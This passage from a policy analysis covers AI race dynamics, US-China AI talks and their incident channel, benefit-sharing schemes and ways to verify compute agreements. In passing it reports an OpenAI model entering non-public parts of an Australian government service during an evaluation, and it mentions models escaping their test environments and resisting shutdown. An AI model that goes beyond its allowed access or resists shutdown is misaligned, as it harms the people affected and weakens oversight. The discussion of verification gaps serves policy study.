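Critics ask why developers don't just slow down if they are so worried. Karpf points out that Amodei's concern did not lead him to delay Anthropic's public offering. A company needs no antitrust waiver to hold back by itself, and Anthropic's pause in releases at the end of November shows that a leader can withstand at least a short pause. But a developer that slows down alone bears the whole loss and removes only its own share of the danger. It would like to promise its rivals that it will stay slow for as long as they do. In the theory of repeated games, conditional promises of this kind sustain restraint. They also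 hold cartels together, so a court might treat such a promise as an invitation to collude.

A law avoids this difficulty, because companies that slow down under a legal order have not conspired with anyone. In September, Amodei had presented slowing down as something for companies to work out with government support. In his November essay, he still called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", but he proposed that Congress require measures including embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing.

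## What have governments agreed about AI so far?

The last step in Amodei's plan for pacing is for democracies to try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, because an American law would not stop Chinese developers. Governments have signed many texts on AI since 2023, and these differ most in what signatories have to give up.

Talks are the easiest thing for governments to agree to, since they take only officials' time. Notification is harder, because a government that reports an accident admits a weakness and may reveal what its developers can build. Limits on use rule out some of the things a state could do with AI it already has. Limits on development would keep it from building certain systems at all, or from building them quickly. Nearly everything governments had agreed by December 2026 was talks, notification or a limit on use. The United States and China had agreed on nothing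 that would slow AI development in either country.

### The United States and China before 2026

Xi Jinping and Joe Biden agreed near San Francisco in November 2023 to start government talks on AI, according to Xinhua's *Xi, Biden agree to establish China-U.S. gov't talks on AI* (2023). Officials met in Geneva the following May but issued no joint statement. According to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, the American team, led by the National Security Council and the State Department, wanted to manage specific risks, while the Chinese team saw the talks more as a way to steady the whole relationship, as climate talks once had. More than two years then passed without another official AI dialogue. Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, finds that gap remarkable given how fast the technology was moving.

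In Lima in November 2024, Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments included this in their accounts of the meeting. It was an easy promise for the United States, which had already made it policy in 2022, and there was little sign that China wanted to let a machine decide. The statement did not cover software that detects attacks or advises leaders. Stanislav Petrov prevented a disaster in 1983 because he doubted his warning system. A president who trusted a more convincing system could launch because of its mistake, even while keeping full control of the decision.

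### The Washington summit

Donald Trump and Xi Jinping revived the talks when they met in Beijing in May 2026. According to The Wire China, American media reported that the AI topics scheduled for the meeting were unexpected behaviour by AI systems, autonomous weapons, and the misuse of open-source tools by non-state groups.

Trade negotiators took over the AI talks between China and the US. China's commerce ministry said the first AI dialogue took place in September, during the eighth round of trade consultations (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). According to an analysis from Fudan University, this was practical because the trade teams already meet often and reliably. But a tariff dispute could interrupt talks about AI accidents, and tariff experts may not know what to ask about a model that has escaped its test environment.

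Xi visited Washington from 23 to 25 September, and each government then published its own list of results. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) quotes the American list, and *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (Xinhua, 2026) gives the Chinese list in full.

| | American text | Chinese text |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
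| Status | The countries "established" it | They "agree on the establishment" of it |
| Purpose | To exchange views on risks and benefits | The same |
| Next exchange | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |
| Alerts | A bilateral communication channel for SI incidents | The same, for AI incidents |

The two texts match closely, which suggests that the negotiators settled the wording together. The White House said both leaders had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, but Beijing kept using "AI". The difference could matter later because many researchers use "superintelligence" only for systems far more capable than people. A government that wanted to hide an accident could argue that the model involved was not capable enough to qualify as superintelligence.

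The Chinese list adds that the two militaries will conclude a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention "as soon as possible". ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026) called the one-page Chinese statement light on details.

The US government also limited how far the talks could go. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, wrote that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", Stan reported.

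### The Shenzhen meeting

On 10 November, ahead of the leaders' next meeting, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the United States and China expected to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command, The Straits Times reported. China's public summary of the dialogue listed neither subject, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

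Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed on human involvement in military decisions. AsiaOne quotes him as saying first that humans should be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes", and then that AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions". The first version would cover a drone picking out a single vehicle, while the second might cover only the order to begin an attack, which no army is known to leave to software.

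The Chinese account doesn't mention military decisions. According to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi said that the two countries should coordinate against AI's safety risks and ensure that it "always remains under human control". He had used nearly the same words in Washington in September. Beijing may have agreed to more in private, but it has not publicly committed to what Bessent described. On 28 November, Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) noted that neither side had explained how the understanding would work.

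Even on Bessent's account, the United States would have to change little, because the Pentagon's directive already requires appropriate human judgement over the use of force. A person probably approved the target in the strike on Minab, so a rule requiring human involvement would not have prevented it.

In Shenzhen, Trump also opposed global rules that could constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). His Commerce Department had tightened its chip controls three days before the meeting. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reported that disputes over chips and export controls remained unresolved. The two governments agreed on AI safety that week because they kept it separate from their demands on other issues.

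By November 17, the two governments had not announced a date for the exchange due that month, and neither appears to have reported since that it took place. Trump and Xi were due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

### What the incident channel lacks

Neither government has said publicly which incidents call for an alert, who would staff the channel or what either side must do after a warning.

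An accident in June 2026 shows why the threshold matters. During an internal training and evaluation exercise, an OpenAI model got into non-public parts of an Australian government service for Medicare statistics. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records. If the model had entered a Chinese ministry's system instead, American officials would have had to decide whether to call Beijing about a harmless intrusion, and Chinese officials who noticed it would have had to decide whether it was espionage. EconoTimes summarises a warning from the political scientist Christopher LaRoche that, without shared criteria, one side could mistake a technical event for an attack.

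The channel's staff could also learn of an incident late. A government can pass on only what its developers have told it, and OpenAI itself did not learn where July's intrusion had come from until days after Hugging Face had contained it. California's SB 53 gives a developer 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger, and the report goes to a state office rather than the Treasury.

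Without a duty to report AI accidents, governments will report them only when it suits them. Suppose an American developer's agents break into a Chinese hospital network. If Washington says nothing, there is a 10% chance that Beijing traces the intrusion and treats it as an attack, which would do the United States 200 units of harm. The expected harm from silence is therefore 20 units. If a warning would remove that risk and cause only 5 units of harm through embarrassment, Washington should send it. But if the warning would also reveal a hacking ability worth 30 units to keep secret, Washington does better to stay silent. Governments have the most reason to hide accidents with their most capable secret models, which may also be the most important accidents to report.

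A duty to respond would matter as much. The receiving government might promise not to retaliate for a fixed period, and the sender might promise to shut the system down and hand over technical details. The published texts contain neither promise and don't limit what either country may build.

### Agreements among many states

The wider agreements follow a similar pattern. The table sorts the main ones by what signatories accepted and shows whether the two leading AI powers joined.

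| Agreement | What it asks for | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration on AI safety, 2023 | Talk | Signed | Signed |
| Call to action on military AI, The Hague, 2023 | Talk | Signed | Signed |
| Blueprint on military AI, Seoul, 2024 | Voluntary limits on use | Signed | Did not sign |
| Paris AI summit statement, 2025 | Talk | Did not sign | Signed |
| Declaration on military AI, A Coruña, 2026 | Voluntary limits on use | Did not sign | Did not sign |
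| New Delhi AI summit declaration, 2026 | Talk | Signed | Signed |

At the first AI summit, held at Bletchley in Britain, 28 countries and the EU acknowledged that the most capable models could cause catastrophic harm. Later summits focused more on investment and access. The United States and China backed away from agreements on military AI as the texts grew more specific. Both endorsed a general call for responsible military AI in 2023, but neither signed a declaration in A Coruña in February 2026 that covered matters such as testing and clear chains of command. Only 35 of the 85 countries attending did. More than 50 states, but not China or Russia, have endorsed a separate declaration on responsible military AI led by the United States.

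Governments sometimes reject agreements for reasons other than the burden of complying. The Paris statement would not have bound the United States to anything, but the Trump administration rejected it, mainly because it disliked the politics of AI regulation.

Companies made the promise that comes closest to limiting development. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, sixteen developers, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and China's Zhipu AI, promised to define thresholds of intolerable risk and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below them. However, each company sets its own thresholds, and later versions of some safety frameworks let developers relax their precautions if a rival does not match them. Governments welcomed the commitments but took on no duty to enforce them.

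States have discussed autonomous weapons at the United Nations since 2014, in a forum that works by consensus, so a single government can block a treaty. The General Assembly decides by majority vote, but its resolutions aren't binding. In December 2024, 166 states voted for further consultations on such weapons and three, including Russia, voted against. The United States joined the opponents a year later. In 2025 the Assembly also created a scientific panel on AI and an annual dialogue on AI governance. The United States voted against appointing the panel's members. In September 2026 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face briefed the Security Council on AI's dangers, according to ABC News. China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries, mostly from the Global South, at a Shanghai conference in July, Asia Times (2026) reported.

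The only binding treaty on AI, which the Council of Europe opened for signature in 2024, requires governments to make sure that AI is consistent with human rights and democracy. It exempts national defence, and China has not signed it.

### First steps or free gestures?

Supporters of the US-China agreements see them as first steps that require little of either country. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, argue that Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking before an emergency. Wang Zichen, of a Beijing think tank, said in an Associated Press report carried by ABC News that working-level contacts and crisis mechanisms could make the stability between the two leaders more durable. Former American officials quoted by Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, also expect talks to reveal something of China's advances and weaknesses.

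On a more sceptical reading, the two governments agreed only where neither had to give anything up. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University told ABC News that both want to avoid a catastrophe, but that aggressive joint action is very difficult because they value AI in global competition.

An agreement that demands nothing of its signatories should do little to change what one side believes about the other. In the earlier example of a race in which each side loses 400 in a disaster, a government would hold back only if it thought its rival was at least 44% likely to do the same. Suppose American officials put that chance at 40%, so that out of 100 possible Chinese governments, 40 would hold back and 60 would race. All 100 would sign up to a dialogue, so a signature would leave the chance at 40%. If an agreement were demanding enough that only 15 of the racers signed, along with all 40 careful governments,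 a signature would raise the chance to 40 out of 55, or 73%. That is above the 44% the United States needs to hold back.

So far the sceptical reading fits the evidence better. The nuclear statement repeated existing American policy, Bessent's military understanding requires little and China has not publicly confirmed it, and neither side slowed any project. The incident channel is the most promising part, because using it could later require a government to disclose something damaging. If Beijing reported an embarrassing accident through it that Washington would not otherwise have discovered, American officials would learn more about Beijing's willingness to cooperate than they could from any summit statement. They would also learn about it if an accident came to light that Beijing had not reported.

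Technical exchanges could also start small. Kyle Chan of Brookings, cited by EconoTimes, suggests sharing information that does not reveal sensitive details, though he warns that distrust could hinder even that. For example, a shared method for testing whether a model resists shutdown would help both countries while revealing little about how to build a stronger model.

### The hotline as a precedent

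Several commentators have compared the channel to the Cold War "red telephone" (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). The original was a teleprinter link. During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, Washington needed nearly twelve hours to receive and decode one of Khrushchev's messages. The American and Soviet governments agreed on a direct line in June 1963, and their leaders used it during the Middle East war of 1967 to explain what their fleets were doing.

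This history partly supports the trust-building reading. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed a treaty banning most nuclear tests less than two months after the hotline agreement, and the first limits on long-range missiles followed in 1972. But the powers had been negotiating over tests since 1958, and the fear caused by the 1962 Cuban missile crisis probably did more than the hotline to bring about the test ban and the missile limits. The superpowers didn't agree on what to report until 1971, when they promised to notify each other immediately of any accident that might detonate a nuclear weapon and to try to make the weapon harmless. The AI channel has no equivalent agreement yet.

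A direct phone line between governments is useful only if both sides answer it. The United States and China have had one between their defence ministries since 2008, but when American forces shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence minister declined to take his American counterpart's call. Chinese officials have tended to treat such contact as a reward for good relations, which makes it least dependable in a crisis.

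The comparison is weaker still because private companies run the most capable AI models and may take days to notice that one has escaped. The Soviet and US governments owned their nuclear weapons and knew roughly where they all were. A missile launch is also hard to mistake for anything else, whereas a runaway AI agent can leave the same traces in a network as a state's hackers. A Soviet leader on the hotline could offer to recall his own ships, but a US president who called Beijing about an escaped agent might have to admit that nobody in the United States knew how to stop it.

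## Can sharing the benefits of AI buy cooperation?

A more demanding AI agreement between the United States and China would probably hurt the side that is behind, because that side would have to give up its chance of winning. The leader could compensate its rival for stopping through benefit sharing, which means giving others part of the money, access or technology that advanced AI produces.

### What each side would accept

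Suppose a leader and a laggard race for a prize of 100. Racing brings a 20% chance of a disaster in which nobody gets anything. If there is no disaster, the leader wins 80% of the time, so racing is worth 64 to the leader (80% of 80) and 16 to the laggard (20% of 80). If the laggard stops and the leader finishes safely, they can divide the full 100, which is 20 more than the race is worth to them combined. Any share for the laggard from 16 to 36 leaves both at least as well off as racing would.

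This bargaining range exists only because racing is dangerous. It would run from 12 to 52 if the chance of disaster were 40%, but only from 19 to 24 if the chance were 5%.

Private information can make both sides so optimistic that no deal is acceptable to both, as in Fearon's example of two states disputing a prize. Suppose both sides put the chance of disaster at 20%, but the leader believes it would win 95% of the time while the laggard puts its own chance at 35%. The leader then expects 76 from racing and will offer at most 24, but the laggard expects 28 and will accept no less. At this level of danger, the two sides can agree only if their estimates of their own chances add up to 125% or less. If both think the danger is only 5%, the limit falls to about 105%.

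Sharing the prize would achieve little if developers were racing for some other reason. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) estimates how much the prize matters, using a model in which three companies race from AI that automates software engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists. In the model, they take 18 months and run a 75% risk of catastrophe. If they followed a common rule on how much compute to devote to research, they would take 69 months and the risk would fall to about 4%. Removing the contest for the prize would achieve more than 90% of that reduction in risk, even if each company still ignored the danger it creates for the others.

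That share depends on the order in which Gan removes the two causes of racing, and averaging over both orders gives 65%. The average falls to 44% if the risk at full speed is 25% instead of 75%. Gan also set the strength of the contest so that the companies would race this fast, so the model can only show what could explain a fast race.

### Technology, access or money

A report from the research organisation GovAI, *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning et al., 2025), distinguishes three things a leading country or company could share.

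| What is shared | What the recipient gains | Security risk | Cost to the giver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Development resources, such as compute, training, data and methods | The means to build its own models | The recipient may build something dangerous or join the race | High, because chips and experts are scarce |
| Access to finished models | The use of AI without the expense of developing it | Criminals or hostile states may misuse the models | Computing bills, subsidies or lower prices |
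| Money, such as cash, aid or dividends | Freedom to spend on whatever it needs most | Low, unless the recipient buys chips with it | Lost income for shareholders or taxpayers |

Market forces already spread some of the benefits of AI. Many models are free to download, and prices have fallen quickly. But in January 2025 a $20 monthly ChatGPT subscription would have cost at least a fifth of the average income in a low-income country, and about a third of the world's population had no reliable internet connection. Sharing money instead of access to AI would avoid these problems, but governments have a poor record on foreign aid. Only five of 31 rich countries met the United Nations aid target in 2023.

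Keeping control over shared AI makes it more secure but can make the promise of access less credible. A developer that provides a model over the internet can cut off a user who abuses it, which is impossible once people have downloaded the model. But a state that gives up its own AI programme in return for access will worry that it could be cut off too. Dennis and colleagues warn that a country that plans around promised benefits could end up more vulnerable than before if the giver withdraws them. In *Reducing Global Imbalances in AI*, Bioni, Pigatto and colleagues (2026) call on the G7 group of rich democracies to offer enforceable guarantees of durable access.

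*AI Benefit-Sharing Framework* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2025), by researchers at Oxford and elsewhere, proposes combining access with safety through three pillars: redistributing economic gains, transferring technology and skills, and preventing the spread of dangerous capabilities. Combining restraint with the benefits makes the arrangement more like a trade than a gift.

Most benefit-sharing proposals are meant for poorer countries, which are not racing to build the most advanced AI. Sharing with them may be fair and may win their support for common safety standards, but it does little to slow the leaders. It may not make the recipients more independent either. In *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing*, Wiaterek and Snoeij (2025) note that poorer countries have often supplied genetic material for medical research without getting a fair share of the resulting products. They expect AI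 benefit sharing to follow a similar path if the United States and China use it to compete for influence. Both countries signed the New Delhi Declaration, which, according to The National (2026), rests on the premise that AI should be shared equitably across humanity. Signing it did not commit either country to pay for that sharing.

### The Windfall Clause

Developers could also commit in advance to donating part of any extremely large profits, as *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues, 2019) proposed. The amount would depend on a company's profits as a share of world output, with rates rising in bands, as with income tax.

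| Profit as a share of world output | Rate owed on profit within the band |
|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | 0% |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% |
| 1% to 10% | 20% |
| Above 10% | 50% |

O'Keefe and colleagues give the example of a company that makes a profit of $5 trillion in 2060, when world output is $268 trillion. It owes nothing on the first $268 billion, 1% of the next $2.412 trillion ($24.12 billion), and 20% of the remaining $2.32 trillion ($464 billion). In total it owes $488.12 billion, just under a tenth of its profit.

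The promise costs a company little if it commits long before it knows whether it will win. For a company with a 1% chance of earning such profits every year from 2060, O'Keefe and colleagues estimate the present cost at about $650 million, although discounting at their stated rate of 10% a year gives closer to $1 billion. The same promise would cost far more for a company that is confident of winning.

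Governments could tax windfall profits instead. O'Keefe and colleagues accept that this might be better overall, but a windfall clause needs only companies' consent and can send money abroad more easily than most taxes. Companies might still evade the clause through accounting tricks or loopholes, and *England & Wales & Windfalls* identifies features of British law that could make it hard to enforce.

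A windfall clause can also make a race safer. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) adds one to the model of Armstrong and colleagues, in which teams give up safety for speed. Suppose two teams know each other's skill, the leader's is 0.5 higher, and each considers a rival's victory as bad as a disaster. The leader chooses a safety level of 0.5, so the chance of disaster is 50%. Now suppose both have promised to donate half of the prize, and each values a donated dollar at 60% of a dollar it keeps. Losing is then less bad, so the leader raises its safety level to 0.8, and the chance of disaster falls to 20%. The leader's expected payoff rises from 0.5 to 0.64 despite the donation, because it is much more likely to get a prize. The loser's rises from 0 to 0.24.

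This effect depends on how much the teams value donated money and how much they donate. If they place no value on donated money, losing is as bad as ever and the safety level stays at 0.5. If they donate a tenth, close to the share in the 2060 example, safety rises only to about 0.53. The original clause would therefore spread wealth without slowing a race much.

Tan reaches a similar conclusion about sharing the prize directly with the loser. In Tan's model, companies rush to deploy AI once its value passes a threshold. According to the formula in Kapelko (2026), *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race*, guaranteeing the loser a quarter of the prize doubles this threshold, and guaranteeing 40% multiplies it by five. If the prize is split equally, companies have no reason to rush.

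Bova and colleagues suggest that a clause should take effect only once every competitor has signed, so that no company puts itself at a disadvantage by signing first. In their model, companies are more willing to join when the race is more dangerous, and they rarely want to leave after learning who is ahead. But under this design, a single competitor can block the clause by refusing to sign.

No leading developer had adopted a Windfall Clause by early 2025, according to Dennis and colleagues. OpenAI had come closest, by capping investors' returns and promising anything above the cap to the nonprofit that controlled it. It dropped the cap when it became a public benefit corporation in October 2025. The attorneys general of California and Delaware obtained 20 concessions before allowing the change, according to Not For Private Gain (2026), a group that monitors the restructuring. The nonprofit,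 now called the OpenAI Foundation, still controls the company and received about 26% of its shares. The shares pay out at any level of profit, but they would yield less than the old cap if profits became enormous.

In March 2026, the OpenAI Foundation pledged $1 billion, partly to help with job losses from AI (Beaty, 2026, *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1 billion to mitigate some of the jobs*), but this doesn't make OpenAI's rivals less afraid of losing to it.

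### Paying in knowledge

A leader can also share technology with a laggard in return for cooperation. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022), a preliminary paper named after the International Atomic Energy Agency, models two states trying to develop transformative AI. Each state can do research, which sometimes produces a useful discovery and sometimes causes an accident that harms both states. Any discovery may win the race, but nobody knows in advance which one will.

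Under the deal in the model, the laggard stops its research. Each time the leader discovers something new, it hands over one older discovery, so the gap between them stays the same. The leader is certain to win, and the laggard gets a growing stock of tested technology without doing more research. Both face fewer accidents because only one of them is experimenting. If the leader stops sharing or the laggard resumes research, they go back to racing.

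Sharing knowledge can secure a laggard's cooperation where cash payments fail. If the leader pays the laggard to stop racing, the gap between them grows until the laggard can no longer catch up, and the leader then has no reason to keep paying. The laggard can foresee this and will resume racing before it happens. The leader foresees that too and stops paying even earlier, so the deal may collapse before it begins. A single large payment is no better, because the laggard can take the money and keep racing. Sharing knowledge keeps the laggard close enough to threaten to resume racing, which gives the leader a lasting reason to honour the deal.

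Whether both states accept the deal depends on how far ahead the leader is. In one of the paper's examples, they agree when the leader is two discoveries ahead. If it is only one ahead, the laggard prefers to race, and if it is three or more ahead, the laggard poses too little threat for the leader to want a deal. If losing the race is much less harmful than in this example, the leader has less to fear from the laggard, and the two states don't reach a deal at any gap. If ordinary AI discoveries are valuable enough in themselves, both states race whatever the gap.

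The deal can work even with some secrecy. If transformative AI is probably a long way off, or accidents are common and do serious damage, the side that is behind may gain nothing from secret research. But Chinese developers are close behind American ones, and if governments think transformative AI is near, China has more reason to keep racing.

Sharing can also backfire by helping a laggard catch up and join a race it would otherwise have stayed out of, a danger Stafford and colleagues had already identified. The technology-sharing model rules this out by keeping the gap constant, but real governments have no agreed way to measure knowledge. A leader might share a technique it considers old and then find that it was what the laggard needed to catch up.

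### What two treaties paid for

The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 is the main precedent for this kind of bargain. The United States and the Soviet Union wanted to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, but many other governments objected to a treaty that let five states keep the bomb and denied it to everyone else. They insisted on something in return, so Article IV promises "the fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and information for peaceful nuclear energy.

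States that renounced nuclear weapons received reactors, fuel, training and safety advice. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which also inspects civilian nuclear sites, runs a technical assistance fund whose target was roughly €90 million a year in the early 2020s. Much larger sums have passed through commercial sales and agreements between individual countries.

In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. Only nine have them today, although about 40 could build them. It is hard to say how much of this restraint resulted from nuclear assistance, because many states had the protection of a nuclear-armed ally, and those that never wanted the bomb gave up little by signing the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

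Stafford and Trager review research which found that states that received civilian nuclear help were more likely to seek weapons, but states that joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty were less likely to start a weapons programme. India, which never joined, made the plutonium for its 1974 nuclear test in a research reactor that Canada had supplied. Most major suppliers then began to require recipients to join non-proliferation agreements, and some states joined to qualify. Assistance seems to have worked better when it was conditional on restraint.

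The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that protects the ozone layer, is a clearer case of paying for restraint. Developing countries had done little to cause the damage and did not want to pay for more expensive refrigerants. In 1990, the parties created the Multilateral Fund, through which rich countries cover the extra cost of switching to safer chemicals. The fund began with $160 million for three years and a promise of up to $80 million more if countries such as China and India joined. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. By the early 2020s, rich countries had contributed more than $4 billion.

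In 1999 the fund agreed to pay China $150 million over ten years to stop producing chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, the main chemicals that damage the ozone layer. It released the money in yearly instalments as China met its targets. China closed its last officially permitted plants in 2007, ahead of schedule. Scientists later traced new emissions of one CFC to eastern China, so some factories had cheated, but those emissions fell after the discovery. The treaty also gave countries an incentive to join by restricting trade with those that stayed out. Still, the fund persuaded large developing countries to accept limits they had resisted.

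CFCs were easier to give up than advanced AI would be. Industry had substitutes, and no country expected CFCs to make it globally dominant. The fund could therefore calculate and pay the extra cost of converting a factory, whereas a government cannot easily put a price on its chance of leading in AI.

Paying for restraint can also encourage the behaviour it is meant to stop. Under a separate UN climate scheme, chemical plants earned valuable credits for destroying a potent greenhouse gas, and some seem to have produced more of it in order to destroy it. A fund that paid states to close advanced AI projects might encourage some to start new ones.

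### Will the winner pay?

Suppose the leader in the opening example promises the laggard 30 after it wins. Racing is worth 16 to the laggard, so it should accept only if it thinks the leader is at least 53% likely to keep its promise. Even if the leader promises 36, the most it can give, the laggard needs to think the chance is at least 44%. Because of the commitment problem, the laggard may reasonably think the chance is lower. Kapelko raises the same difficulty for a Windfall Clause between states.

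The leader could pay in instalments while the laggard holds back. If it pays 3 in each of ten periods, neither side can lose much before it notices that the other has stopped cooperating. The United States tried this with North Korea in 1994. A US-led consortium supplied 500,000 tonnes of fuel oil a year and began building two reactors, while North Korea froze its plutonium production. The freeze lasted eight years, collapsing in 2002 after the United States accused North Korea of secretly enriching uranium and the consortium stopped the oil. The instalments limited what each side could lose and delayed plutonium production, but they did not stop it permanently. The leader also has to pay instalments from its present wealth, because it has not yet won the prize.

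Another option is to give the laggard shares in the leading developers before anyone wins. Because the laggard would already own part of the winning company, it would not have to rely on the winner's generosity. Dennis and colleagues describe a version in which a public body buys shares across the AI industry and distributes the dividends internationally. Rivals could also own parts of each other. If each held 30% of the other, the winner would keep 70% of the gains and the loser would get 30%. As the earlier race example showed, such a split makes restraint worthwhile at much lower levels of danger.

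Shares are only as secure as the laws that protect them. A company can issue new shares that reduce the value of existing ones, and a government can nationalise the company or freeze foreign holdings. Western governments froze about $300 billion of Russia's central bank reserves in 2022. If relations broke down, China would have to expect the United States to freeze its shares in an American developer.

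The leader could instead place assets in escrow, where a third party holds them until both sides have kept their promises. This has worked between hostile governments. In January 1981, the United States moved almost $8 billion of frozen Iranian assets into an account held by Algeria's central bank at the Bank of England. Algeria released the money to settle the agreed claims once the American hostages had left Iran. But that exchange took hours, and everyone could see whether the hostages were free. An escrow for AI might have to last for decades in a country that the winner could not intimidate, and would have to hold something that kept its value after AI had transformed the economy.

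Kapelko proposes collecting money during the race, which avoids depending on the winner. A neutral matchmaker would help developers share compute and data, charge a fee on each deal and spend the proceeds on alignment research. Developers would join voluntarily because the deals are profitable. But the deals would also speed up AI, and the scheme would make the race safer only if the fees funded research that did not speed it up further. This is hard to guarantee because alignment research often improves capabilities too.

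### When a share of the money is not enough

A state that fears domination may refuse even a guaranteed payment. Suppose the laggard in the opening example considers living under the leader's power a loss of 100. Racing is now worth minus 48 to it, because it expects to gain 16 but has a 64% chance of losing 100. If it accepts the deal, the leader is certain to win, so the laggard is certain to lose 100 and would need a payment of at least 52 to agree. The leader will still pay no more than 36, so money alone cannot produce a deal. In this example, the bargaining range disappears once the laggard values the loss at more than about 56.

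An agreement that reduces the laggard's fear of losing can win its cooperation even when a larger payment cannot. If the laggard had enough control over the winning system to cut the feared loss from 100 to 30, it would accept the deal without any payment, because minus 30 is better than minus 48. Such control might include a vote on how the leader uses its most powerful models, or defensive technology that would protect the laggard from them. The Multilateral Fund is a modest precedent for sharing control. Developing countries hold half the seats on its executive committee, and a contested decision needs a majority in each group, rich and developing.

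Dennis and colleagues suggest that a dominant United States might share some benefits with competitors to reassure them about their basic security, though they expect this to be politically harder than sharing with friendly countries. The nuclear precedent gives a competitor that is behind in AI reason to be cautious about such an offer. The nuclear powers did provide reactors and training to other states. But the Non-Proliferation Treaty also commits its parties to pursue nuclear disarmament, and more than fifty years later the United States and Russia each still have thousands of the warheads that made other states feel unequal.

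## How could each side check that the other keeps its word?

A leader that pays its rival in instalments to hold back needs to know whether the rival has stopped. Even without payments, each side needs to know this about the other before it risks holding back too. By late 2026, outsiders could find most large data centres but had no proven way to tell what a rival's chips were computing.

### What there is to check

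*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides verification into two tasks. A state first has to check that its rival's declared computing work follows the rules. For example, it has to confirm that the declared training run produced the model and that the model got the test results the developer reported. It then has to check that the rival is doing no undeclared work, either in data centres it knows about or in secret ones.

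Outsiders can spot a large data centre because the building is conspicuous and needs a great deal of power and cooling. They can also estimate the total number of advanced AI chips, because so few companies make them. But they can't tell from outside the building whether the chips are training a new model or answering customers' questions, how large a training run is, or whether anyone tested a model before its release.

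Even perfect checking shows only that a state has followed the rule. Baker and colleagues note that proving a model took fewer than a certain number of operations to train does not prove that the rule addresses the danger.

### Finding data centres and chips

In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) compare eight proposals for checking AI agreements and ask how small a computing site can be before it escapes notice, measuring size in equivalent Nvidia H100 chips. A site with 10,000 chips draws about 10 megawatts and fits in 2,000 square metres, but needs cooling equipment that normally serves much larger buildings. In one test, a program that searches satellite images found every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed every smaller one in its sample. A site with 1,000 chips can use the same kind of chillers as a hospital or supermarket, and 100 chips fit in a 12-metre container.

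Electricity records also become less useful as sites get smaller. A 2023 estimate put the number of data centres above 10 megawatts at between 335 and 1,325 worldwide, few enough to investigate one by one. But millions of ordinary businesses each use at least as much power as a site with 100 chips.

Researchers using public sources can trace more chips to owners than to buildings. Epoch AI looked only for large sites and located ones holding about 3 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips, or 15%. It traced 15.7 million chips to their owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace much of the rest, leaving perhaps a million unaccounted for, enough for 100 secret sites of 10,000 chips each. They conclude that nobody can rule out a deliberately hidden site of 10,000 to 100,000 chips, though intelligence agencies may see more than public researchers.

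New chips are easier to track than old ones. TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced AI chips, according to the UN's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025). An international register could record each chip's movement from the factory to a data centre. Inspectors could then compare the chips' identifying numbers with the register and check the site's electricity meter, two of the methods in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025). If the operator declares 10,000 chips that should draw 10 megawatts and the meter shows 13, the operator has to explain the difference.

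### Checking what the chips do

*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes that companies log all their computing work in GPU-hours (one chip working for one hour) and disclose what share goes into making AI more capable. In one example, pacing would reduce that share from 66% to 20%. Dean and Larsen think the basic method would be too easy to cheat, but that extra auditing could limit the error to about 6%. If that means 6% of all the work, a developer with a million chips could still hide the work of 60,000 chips, far more than a large secret site would need.

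An inspector can test a log by rerunning some of the logged work on trusted computers and comparing the results. If 2% of the entries are false, rerunning 100 random entries has an 87% chance of exposing at least one. But rerunning entries cannot reveal work the operator never logged, so inspectors also need an independent measure of how busy the chips were.

One way to check what a chip is doing is to measure the electric current it draws. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) compares this current with recordings of permitted work. In the experiment, the method caught every type of disguised training and raised no false alarms when the chips were generating text as declared. But the method depends on having recordings of every permitted kind of work, as it did in the experiment, and a monitor that passes its tests can still miss other hidden work. Monitoring is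 also harder when training is spread over many chips and machines, as it is at leading developers.

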